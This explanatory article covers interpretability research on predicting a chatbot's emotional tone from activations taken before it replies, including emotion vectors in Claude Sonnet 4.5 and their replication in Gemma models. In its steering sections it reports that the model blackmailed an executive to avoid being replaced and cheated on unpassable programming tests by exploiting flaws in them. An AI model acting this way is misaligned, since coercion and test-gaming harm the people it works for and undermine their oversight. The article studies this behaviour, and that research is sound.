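# Predicting a language model's tone from its internal activations before it replies

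## What a model's internal state holds before the first word of a reply

A pre-reply reading is a measurement of a language model's internal state after the model has processed a prompt and before it has produced any of the reply. A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running one repeatedly. Each run produces many intermediate numbers, which make up the internal state. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that some of these numbers track properties a human reader would recognise, such as whether a film review is favourable. A more recent idea is to use the numbers at the end of the prompt to predict whether the reply will sound warm or cold, sure or hesitant, and what form it will take.

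### From the prompt to the first token

Before a chat model replies, the software around it places the user's message in a transcript that names the speakers and ends with "Assistant:", and the model continues from there. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic call this final colon the "Assistant colon". Templates differ between models, but every prompt has a last token. This is the natural place to read the model's activations because by then the model has processed everything the user wrote.

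A token is the unit in which the model handles text: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks each token up in a table that supplies a list of numbers for it, then passes all the lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Its attention part copies information into a token's list from the lists of earlier tokens, which is how a colon can come to reflect the message before it. Its feed-forward part works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list and leave the old contents in place. With h for one token's list and l for the number of the layer, the step, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

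h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. Each layer writes to it, later layers read from it, and information stays there unless some layer removes it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per activation. That comes to about 212,000 numbers for one token across all layers.

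After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the program samples a token from them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. This procedure produces the first token of the reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The program then appends the new token to the transcript, runs it through the layers, and repeats the procedure until the reply ends.

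### Why the same state might bear on later text

Through attention, the activation at the last prompt token can influence later words in the reply, although this procedure does not obviously require it to hold more than a good guess about one word. When the program computes the fiftieth token of a reply, attention reads the results stored for all earlier tokens, including the last prompt token. Those results never change, because the computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Whatever the layers computed at the Assistant colon therefore stays available for the whole reply.

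Models often store such information at punctuation marks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models gather the sentiment of a clause at commas, full stops and names, which carry no sentiment themselves, and that later computation uses it from there. Erasing the sentiment information from a model's activations removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and erasing it only at the commas removed 36%.

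Because of how models are trained, their internal state before a reply may hold information that is useful later in it. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token at every position in a text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total error. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain that the adjustment to the computation at one position includes terms for the error at that position and at every later one. Training can therefore reward a feature at token 20 that does nothing for token 21 but helps a great deal with token 60. They call this pre-caching. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features that best predict the next token may also help with later ones, without any preparation for them.

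To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task, where the right output was sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs, ordinary training gave errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic training gave errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answers zero scores 1.26. So this kind of network can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. The effect was much weaker on natural text. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens at all. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters. These models are all small by present standards, so the trend is probably a better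 guide to a current chatbot than the GPT-2 figure.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added another route, circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training favours for its use in one place also appears in places where it has no immediate use. They repeated the myopic comparison with tiny models of children's stories and found a far larger penalty than in the GPT-2 experiment, 3.29 against 2.53. Nearly all the grammatical features still formed under myopic training. The exception was a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage is, which pre-caching helped to form.

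Rofin and colleagues' result for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, suggests the opposite. They fitted a simple map from an activation to tokens a few places ahead, and it relied more on features that served the next token than on features that looked pre-cached. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the map reached only about five tokens past the next one, and the tone of a reply extends over hundreds. How far ahead the prompt's influence can be seen also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the amount of information shared between the computation on a prompt and the model's states during generation faded quickly on one task, a formal grammar, but persisted or even grew on another.

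An activation can help predict a reply's tone whether or not it contains a plan. If warmth in the first sentence and warmth in the fifth depend on the same features, an activation that carries those features will help predict both. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the activations that produce the first reply token to predict properties that the token doesn't determine, such as the length of the whole reply, with accuracy well above chance. They call this "planning", which is a stronger claim than successful prediction requires.

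### Probes, directions and steering

A probe is a small model that estimates a property from the activations of a large one. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. To build one for tone, a researcher would run the large model on many prompts, store the activation at the end of each prompt, label each reply as warm or cold, and fit the weights to predict the labels.

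In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to name the emotion in people's short accounts of events in their lives, and fitted linear probes at every layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the probes' accuracy stopped improving at about layer 10 of 16, and the signal grew stronger towards the end of the prompt's last five tokens. These results help in choosing which layer and token to probe. They are weaker evidence about tone, because the emotion belonged to text the model had already processed and its name was the next token. The researchers also kept only the accounts that the model had labelled correctly.

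A difference-of-means vector requires no fitting. The researcher averages the activations for examples with a property and subtracts the average for a comparison set, which gives a direction in the space of activations. Tigges and colleagues compared this method with a fitted linear probe in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical. Emotion vectors, for concepts such as "calm", and persona vectors, for traits such as empathy, are both differences of means.

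Such a vector then works as a ruler. The projection of an activation a onto a vector b is

s = (a · b) / ||b||

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the lists a and b, and ||b|| is the length of b, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses this projection to score a chatbot's likely personality from its instructions.

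This example uses three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose the activations before warm replies average (3, 2, 0) and those before cold replies average (1, 0, 1). The difference is b = (2, 2, −1), and its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. A new prompt gives the activation a = (2, 1, −1). Its score is (4 + 2 + 1)/3 = 7/3. Another prompt gives (0, 1, 1), which scores (0 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

The two scores can be interpreted by comparing them with the scores of the warm and cold averages, which are 10/3 and 1/3. The first prompt scores above the halfway point of about 1.83, on the warm side, and the second scores the same as the cold average. Different activations can have the same score, as (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) do, because projection keeps only the position along b. The direction b also reflects any difference between the two sets of examples, not just tone. If the warm replies in the sample were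 also longer, or mostly about pets, the score will partly measure length or pets.

A fitted probe can learn to do the task itself, a weakness Wu and colleagues mention when they explain their precautions. It may compute the answer from information in the activation even if the large model never does. A good probe score therefore shows that the answer can be extracted from the activation, but does not show whether the model uses it.

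Researchers usually check that by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text and seeing whether the output changes. In the example, subtracting b once from (2, 1, −1) leaves (0, −1, 0) and lowers the score by the length of b, from 7/3 to −2/3. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and pushed its activations increasingly far in the negative direction. The continuations became steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. Such a test is good evidence that a direction influences tone, but it does not measure how well the unaltered score predicts a reply, because the push can move activations outside their normal range, a risk the experimenters raised.

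### What a forecast predicts, and how to grade it

Emotional tone is how a reply comes across, for example caring, alarmed or cheerful. Planned style covers the reply's form, such as how long it runs, whether it uses a list, or which rhyme a line of verse will end on. "Confidence" can mean two things. A correctness forecast estimates whether the coming answer will be right. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, the difference between "definitely" and "I may be wrong about this". A chatbot can sound sure of a false answer, so measuring one does not measure the other. Research papers do not always distinguish the two. The task that Dong and colleagues call "answer confidence" is predicting whether the model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, regardless of how the answer is worded.

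The experiments use standard measures to score their forecasts. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. For a simple straight-line fit it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained. AUROC applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the outcome occurred received a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

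Held-out testing means scoring a probe only on examples that weren't used to build it. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred training examples by chance, and its score on those examples is then worthless. Dong and colleagues used 60% of their data to fit the probe, 20% to choose among versions of it and 20% for the final test. They also tried probes on prompts from a different dataset, which is a harder test and closer to a user's situation. Even a high held-out score should be compared with a text baseline, which predicts from the words of the prompt alone. A single prompt can also lead to different replies when the model samples its tokens.

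### From one neuron to many emotions

This research predates the current kind of language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character code, and found that one of its 4,096 units could sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy. Fixing the value of this "sentiment neuron" changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In October 2023, Tigges and colleagues showed that a single direction plays a similar role in later models. That same month, *Representation Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), named the wider practice and divided it into reading and control, with emotion among its examples. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps that division. Researchers have since moved from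 plain positive and negative to separate emotions, as Hollowell recounts, and in April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues published vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

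## Emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it answers

Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion vectors mainly to study how emotion concepts affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. Only one small experiment in their paper tests whether a reading at the Assistant colon predicts the tone of the reply. Most of the other experiments are indirectly relevant because they help establish what the vectors measure.

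### Building the vectors

For raw material, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write paragraph-length stories in which a character feels a given emotion, covering each emotion word on their list. They supplied 100 premises, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller who misses an important event because of a late flight, and asked for 12 stories per premise for each emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all.

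The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. The stories for "nervous", for example, are full of sweaty palms and bouncing legs. Without the ban, the vector for "nervous" might have detected little more than the word. The researchers read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the intended feeling.

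Next they ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations at every layer. For each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m_e is the average of these results over the stories for emotion e, and m is the average across all the emotions, the first version of the vector is

v_e = m_e − m

This makes every vector relative to other emotional stories. A high "calm" score means that an activation resembles the calm stories more than it resembles the average emotional story, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean a neutral tone.

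These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers added a cleaning step. They generated dialogues about code, history and similar matters, under instructions that forbade any feeling or pleasantry, and computed the principal components of the model's activations on them. Principal components are the directions along which a set of data varies most, each at right angles to the rest. The researchers kept enough of them to account for half the variance, and subtracted from each emotion vector the part that lay along them. For components u_1 to u_k, each of length 1, the result is

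v_e′ = v_e − (v_e · u_1) u_1 − … − (v_e · u_k) u_k

In the earlier three-number example, suppose neutral text varied mainly in the third number, so the only component was (0, 0, 1). Cleaning would then change the vector (2, 2, −1) to (2, 2, 0). Cleaning made some readings vary less from one token to the next, and the main findings held without it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of cleaning to emotion vectors from two small Qwen models. The cleaning improved the vectors' match with labelled emotions but did not consistently help them predict whether a text was positive or negative.

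Unless they state otherwise, Sofroniew and colleagues take their readings at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Some are plain projections, and others are cosine similarities, which divide the projection by the length of the activation and so fall between −1 and 1.

Several checks suggested that the vectors represent the right concepts. Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens it makes more likely, and for "desperate" these include "urgent" and "bankrupt". Hollowell found a similar match between vectors and tokens in Gemma 2 27B. The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. For the 45 words that also appear in a study of human ratings, position on this axis correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. The researchers did not find this surprising, since a much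 simpler model of word meanings might produce the same result.

A more relevant check took readings at the Assistant colon for twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about a dog's death raised "sad", and one about a break-in raised "afraid". All twelve also raised "loving", whatever the user's mood. That would make sense if the readings partly reflect the upcoming reply, because Claude tends to answer such messages with sympathy.

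### The Assistant colon experiment

In most of those messages, the user's emotion matches the tone of a fitting reply. A high "sad" reading after news of a dog's death could reflect the user's grief, the condolences to come, or both. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion and the reply's tone should differ, all ending with "What do you think?"

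One user feels nervous about AI, and another has just lost a job after fifteen years. A third complains of a useless answer, and a fourth faces a boring sales report. Three are taking risks: one has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, one is ignoring chest pains, and one plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The last has learned that honey never spoils. The user with chest pains is sure they are nothing to worry about, but a good reply would sound worried.

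The researchers first compared emotion readings at the full stop ending the user's statement with readings at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose substantially between the two points on every prompt, although only the closing question and the marker for the Assistant's turn come between them.

The researchers then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with readings on the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop. These correlations correspond to about 76% and 35% of the variation in the reply readings. The replies also appear to fit the readings in tone, as the one about the cryptocurrency opens with concern and the one about the honey opens with delight.

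This is the most direct evidence that the state at the colon predicts a reply's emotional content, but eight prompts are very few. If each prompt counts as one independent observation, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.43 to 0.98 for the higher correlation and −0.20 to 0.91 for the lower one. The colon's advantage could therefore be much smaller than it looks. Scoring many emotion vectors on each prompt adds data points but no new situations, and it can inflate the result. For example, if "loving" is high before and during every reply, it raises a pooled correlation without distinguishing one reply from another.

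The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If they described the same data points, the readings at the full stop and the colon would together predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is implausible because the reply is sampled. The 0.11 comes from a separate plot and probably covers a different selection of points, so it is safer to treat it as a sign that the readings change between the two places than to combine it with the others.

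A bigger limitation is that the researchers scored the replies with the same vectors they used on the prompts. The 0.87 correlation therefore measures how closely the vectors' readings on the prompts match their readings on the replies. If the "calm" vector partly measures formal wording, its readings could be high both before and during a formal reply, and the correlation would be strong even if no reader found the reply calm. The experiment had no human ratings of the replies, which would have caught such an error.

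The colon's position may also have helped, because its activation directly produces the reply's first token, whereas the full stop is several tokens further back. Twenty tokens is only about a sentence, and some samples break off mid-sentence. The experiment therefore supports predicting how the model represents a reply's opening much more strongly than predicting how the whole reply will come across to a reader.

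### Does the reading follow meaning?

To rule out that the probes were merely counting gloomy and cheerful words, which might work on many prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues changed a prompt's meaning while keeping its wording almost constant. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before the reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

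In a second version, the user feels great, has no pain left, and asks for help getting more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap peaked at the colon. The user is equally cheerful in both cases despite the danger of the larger dose, so the user's tone does not explain the gap.

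In another test, the prompt describes a couple planning an anniversary party with friends and live music, after a sentence saying that things between them have been either "really hard" or "really good". In early layers, the readings for the two versions differed at the word "hard" or "good" but were almost the same during the identical description of the party. In late layers, some of the difference persisted throughout, and at the colon the "happy" reading was substantially higher in the good version. This may reflect the tone of the coming reply, since congratulating a thriving couple calls for a different tone than advising a struggling one.

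Negation gave a similar result. Early layers responded much the same way whether the user said they were feeling an emotion or said they were not, but by the late layers the reading for the negated emotion had fallen to near zero. This is also a good reason to take readings two thirds of the way through the model, since an early-layer reading would have shown the emotion that the user denied having.

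These tests make a word-counting explanation unlikely, at least for the examples chosen. They are less helpful for distinguishing the model's assessment of a situation from its preparation of a tone. An 8,000-milligram dose is dangerous and also calls for an alarmed reply, so a "terrified" reading at the colon could come from either. In that test, the reading was already higher during the user's words, which the researchers interpret as an assessment of the situation.

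### How long a reading lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vector readings as "local", meaning that each reflects the emotion most relevant to the present text or the text about to follow. They found no persistence like that of human sadness, which can last through cheerful reading after terrible news. In 16 scenarios with two people in different moods, mentioning one person again, even just as "her", brought back the reading for that person's emotion in the later layers, while the reading for the other's stayed low.

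The same vectors represent emotions for every character, including Claude. When Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. A high "sad" reading after a request for a tragic story may therefore reflect the story more than the tone Claude will take with the user.

The model represents the two speakers' emotions separately. Using generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion, the researchers found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. The results were much the same when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". When they added the vector for a frightened current speaker while the model answered a simple greeting, it sounded frightened. Adding the vector for a frightened other speaker made it offer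 reassurance. The same activations can therefore represent both a user's fear and the calm reply it calls for, and a probe can distinguish them if it uses the right set of vectors.

Perhaps a lasting mood exists and story-based vectors simply miss it. To look for one, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe, a linear probe that outputs a probability for each of several categories, to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had. The training dialogues came in five kinds, according to whether and how the emotion showed:

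| The speaker's emotion in the dialogue | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Openly expressed | 71.3% |
| Hidden behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, on a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing someone else | 82.6% |

Guessing would give 6.7%, so the probe appeared to work. But when the researchers ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very weak, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot find, or recall it through attention when it becomes relevant. The result also shows that a good held-out score is weak evidence when the test examples come from the same generator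 as the training examples.

The search did find "emotion deflection" vectors, which are active when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't show. When users insulted Claude, it answered calmly. The vector for deflected anger was active during its answer, and the ordinary "angry" vector was not. The steering results do not support calling this hidden anger. Adding the deflection vectors made characters deny their feelings and had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail in a later test.

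If readings are local, the one at the colon will become outdated as the reply continues. In one example, a user believes that their late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. "Loving" was strongly active while Claude acknowledged that this belief was comforting, then fell as Claude explained that brains are good at finding patterns. A single forecast of "warm" would have fitted the first part of the reply better than the second.

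### Steering, blackmail and composed cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with the emotion vectors to check whether it uses them. Adding a vector at a strength of 0.5, or half the typical length of an activation, while the model completed "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely and the words for other emotions less likely.

One experiment compared emotion readings taken without steering to the effects of steering. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that produced higher "blissful" readings tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71, while the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across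 35 emotions, those whose readings correlated more strongly with the scores also tended to have larger steering effects, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes it less likely that steering works only by forcing the model into states it would never otherwise reach.

For the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another system will replace Alex within minutes, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished version too often recognised the scenario as a test to blackmail anyone in it. They steered at a strength of 0.05:

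| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The paper reports the 22% figure for a single scenario, but Sofroniew and colleagues attribute it to a suite of similar scenarios in a shorter summary for general readers. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant. "Angry" increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

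The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers wrote six variants of the scenario and ran each fifty times. Variants that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings at the Assistant colon. The outcome here was the model's behavior, whereas the experiment on tone used the emotion vectors to measure both the predictor and the outcome. But there were only six prompts, and the correlation was imperfect. The colon reading is also identical in all fifty runs of a variant, so it can help predict how often blackmail will occur but not in which runs.

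The results on cheating matter most for inferring tone from such a reading. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they increased "desperate" steering from −0.1 to +0.1, and fell from about 65% to about 10% as they did the same with "calm".

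One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python allows. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time, by checking a few entries for a regular pattern and then applying a formula. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05 made it cheat every time. Steering away from "calm" produced capital letters, interrupted sentences and an open question about whether to cheat. In the "desperate" example, the model's reasoning was orderly and showed no clear sign of emotion.

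A high "desperate" reading can therefore accompany a composed reply. The text showing this came from artificially steered activations, but a milder case occurred without steering. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector was strongly active while the model decided what to do, and the email it then wrote was polite and careful. A display that predicted tone directly from the reading would have been wrong about that email's tone, even if it gave a useful warning about the behaviour.

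It is harder to judge how much of the steering effect is specific to emotion. Different emotion vectors had different effects, which suggests that the direction of the push matters as well as its size. Khan and colleagues used a stricter control in their two Qwen models. They removed the part of each activation that lay along eight emotion directions, and compared the damage with that from removing equally large random parts. When the models classified tweets as positive or negative, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing the random parts. On film reviews the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and their two-way classification task are very different from Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail, but the comparison shows that part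 of what looks like an emotional effect can come from disturbing the model in any way.

### How post-training shifted the readings

A base model already has emotion vectors, because it has to predict what people in all kinds of text will do and say. To see what post-training changes, Sofroniew and colleagues took readings at the colon after "Assistant" in Sonnet 4.5 and in its base model. The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally difficult messages, such as excessive praise or questions about shutting the model down. They used the same vectors for both models, assuming that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training.

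The largest increases after post-training were in quiet, inward emotions such as "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable". "Spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" fell the most. The average cosine similarity rose from −0.014 to 0.027 for "brooding" and fell from −0.002 to −0.030 for "playful". Overall, the readings moved towards low arousal (low intensity) and somewhat towards unpleasant emotions. The shifts on neutral and difficult prompts had a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have changed the readings in general, not only on upsetting prompts.

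The replies changed in a similar direction. When told that it was wise and basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a little uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that post-training moved Claude away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. After post-training, the highest average reading was for "empathetic", and the averages for "serene" and "grateful" had risen, so the readings do not suggest a miserable assistant.

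Forecasting tone from a reading therefore requires a baseline from the same model. A slightly gloomy score that would be unusual for the base model is ordinary for Sonnet 4.5. The average "happy" reading fell from 0.011 to −0.006 after post-training, but this does not show that Claude's typical reply sounds unhappy.

### The dispute over calling these states emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, which the model produces through internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that even the claim that Claude has functional emotions goes too far. In their account, emotions have two functions: interpreting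 a situation in light of what matters to the individual, and reorganising how the individual processes information. Their objection does not depend on consciousness, a body or facial expressions.

They give Claude partial credit for interpretation, since its readings respond flexibly to context. But they are troubled that each emotion has one consistent vector. Researchers have largely failed to find a consistent signature in the brain for fear or anger, which vary between people and occasions. They argue that a fixed fear vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than a state of being afraid.

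This part of the objection is weaker than it seems, because the consistency comes from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories gives a single direction for "afraid" however much the individual cases differ. The vector is therefore poor evidence for a uniform state of fear in Claude, as Goldenberg and Gross say, but it also doesn't show that Claude's processing lacks the variety found in people.

Goldenberg and Gross's second argument is that fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes last for a while, whereas a language model performs the same sequence of computations for every token. In their view, its emotion vectors alter the output just as any other feature of the context would. The sequence is fixed, but the attention weights within it depend on the activations. Researchers could measure whether a "desperate" state concentrates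 attention on a threat, but Goldenberg and Gross infer the answer from the architecture. They say they would be persuaded by lasting changes across several parts of the system, in attention, speed and the likelihood of different responses. The system would not have to be a single living body, since they already accept that groups of people can have collective emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state, and they note that the vectors apply to the user and to fictional characters as readily as to Claude. They acknowledge that their stories were artificial and that the vectors probably still reflect some quirks of that material. They do not regard emotions as special among the concepts a model represents, and expect that it also represents hunger and fatigue. They advise reading the results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these concepts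 influence behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly judges that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts and does not establish complete artificial emotions.

Calling the vectors *just* part of playing a character understates their role, because Claude does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what Claude does. Whether Claude experiences anything remains an open question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses one reading on which the vectors show only what models have learned to imitate and are no evidence of consciousness, and another that treats them as signals of good and bad available throughout the system.

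A forecast of tone could work on any of these views, since it does not require Claude to feel the emotion named. An objection from Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, affects the forecast more directly. Peiris argues that the vectors may track kinds of situation, such as having few options and little time, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would pick them up too. Sofroniew and colleagues admit that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors. Peiris thinks this understates the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion words will find whatever correlates with them.

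Peiris's main evidence from the original paper is that the model's writing stayed composed while it cheated, even with the desperation vector strengthened. If desperation were driving the model, strengthening it should have made the writing look desperate. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because people can act out of desperation while sounding calm, and in the blackmail test the same vector did make the model's reasoning frantic. Peiris proposes comparing emotion readings with other features of the model's activations during the same episodes, including some from a later Claude model. If the situational explanation is right, a "desperate" reading at the colon will predict a desperate tone only where the situation and the tone usually occur together.

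## Attempts to repeat the emotion readings in open models

Anthropic keeps the weights of Sonnet 4.5 private, and Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories. Other researchers have had to check the emotion vectors by rebuilding them from the published description in models whose activations anyone can inspect. They have mostly recovered the same arrangement of emotions. Readings on individual messages have replicated less well, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the Assistant colon experiment.

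### The rebuild in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell published the closest replication in September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the original list of emotions and premises. Hollowell ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and applied the original averaging and cleaning steps. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. The readings came from layer 31 of 46, about two thirds of the way through the model. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so assistant training cannot explain any agreement with Claude. But because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors reflect how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it.

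Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, or how activated or intense it is. The main axis of Gemma's vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5. Both figures use the same 45 rated words. The 95% interval for Gemma runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Sonnet 4.5's value, so the gap could be due to chance. The match with valence also held for smaller sets of emotions and across the model's layers.

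The second axis correlated with arousal at 0.67, almost the same as the original 0.66, but Hollowell does not count this as a successful replication. The median correlation fell to 0.43 with random subsets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, and arousal moved to a different axis in two out of three subsets. The correlation was also unstable across layers. It was 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive only from layer 27 onwards.

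Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, then applied the recipe to six Gemma 2 models, a base and a chat version at each of three sizes. Valence correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, but arousal correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. The smallest model has 26 layers, and two thirds of that is 17.33, which rounds to layer 17. In its base version, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Rounding up instead of down could therefore considerably change a reading of how excited or subdued a reply will sound.

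### Why the wrong emotion can win

A forecast has to work on a single message rather than on an average over 1,200 stories. Hollowell tested this with 12 short scenarios that each imply an emotion, and the intended emotion's vector did not give the highest raw score in any of them.

The cause seems to be that each vector has its own baseline. Suppose m is the average activation over many messages and d is whatever distinguishes the present one, so that a = m + d. The projection onto the vector b_e for emotion e is then

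s_e = (m · b_e) / ||b_e|| + (d · b_e) / ||b_e||

The first term is an offset. It is the same for every message but differs from one emotion to another, so an emotion with a large offset can score highest whatever the message says. In this made-up example, "stubborn" has a large offset:

| Message | Sad | Happy | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog has died | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| A baby has taken her first steps | 1 | 4 | 9 |
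| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 |

"Stubborn" scores highest for both messages, although its score is the same for each and so can't distinguish them. Centring subtracts each emotion's average score across the messages from its score for each message. The first message then scores 1.5 for "sad", −1.5 for "happy" and 0 for "stubborn", and the second scores −1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the right emotion now scores highest for both.

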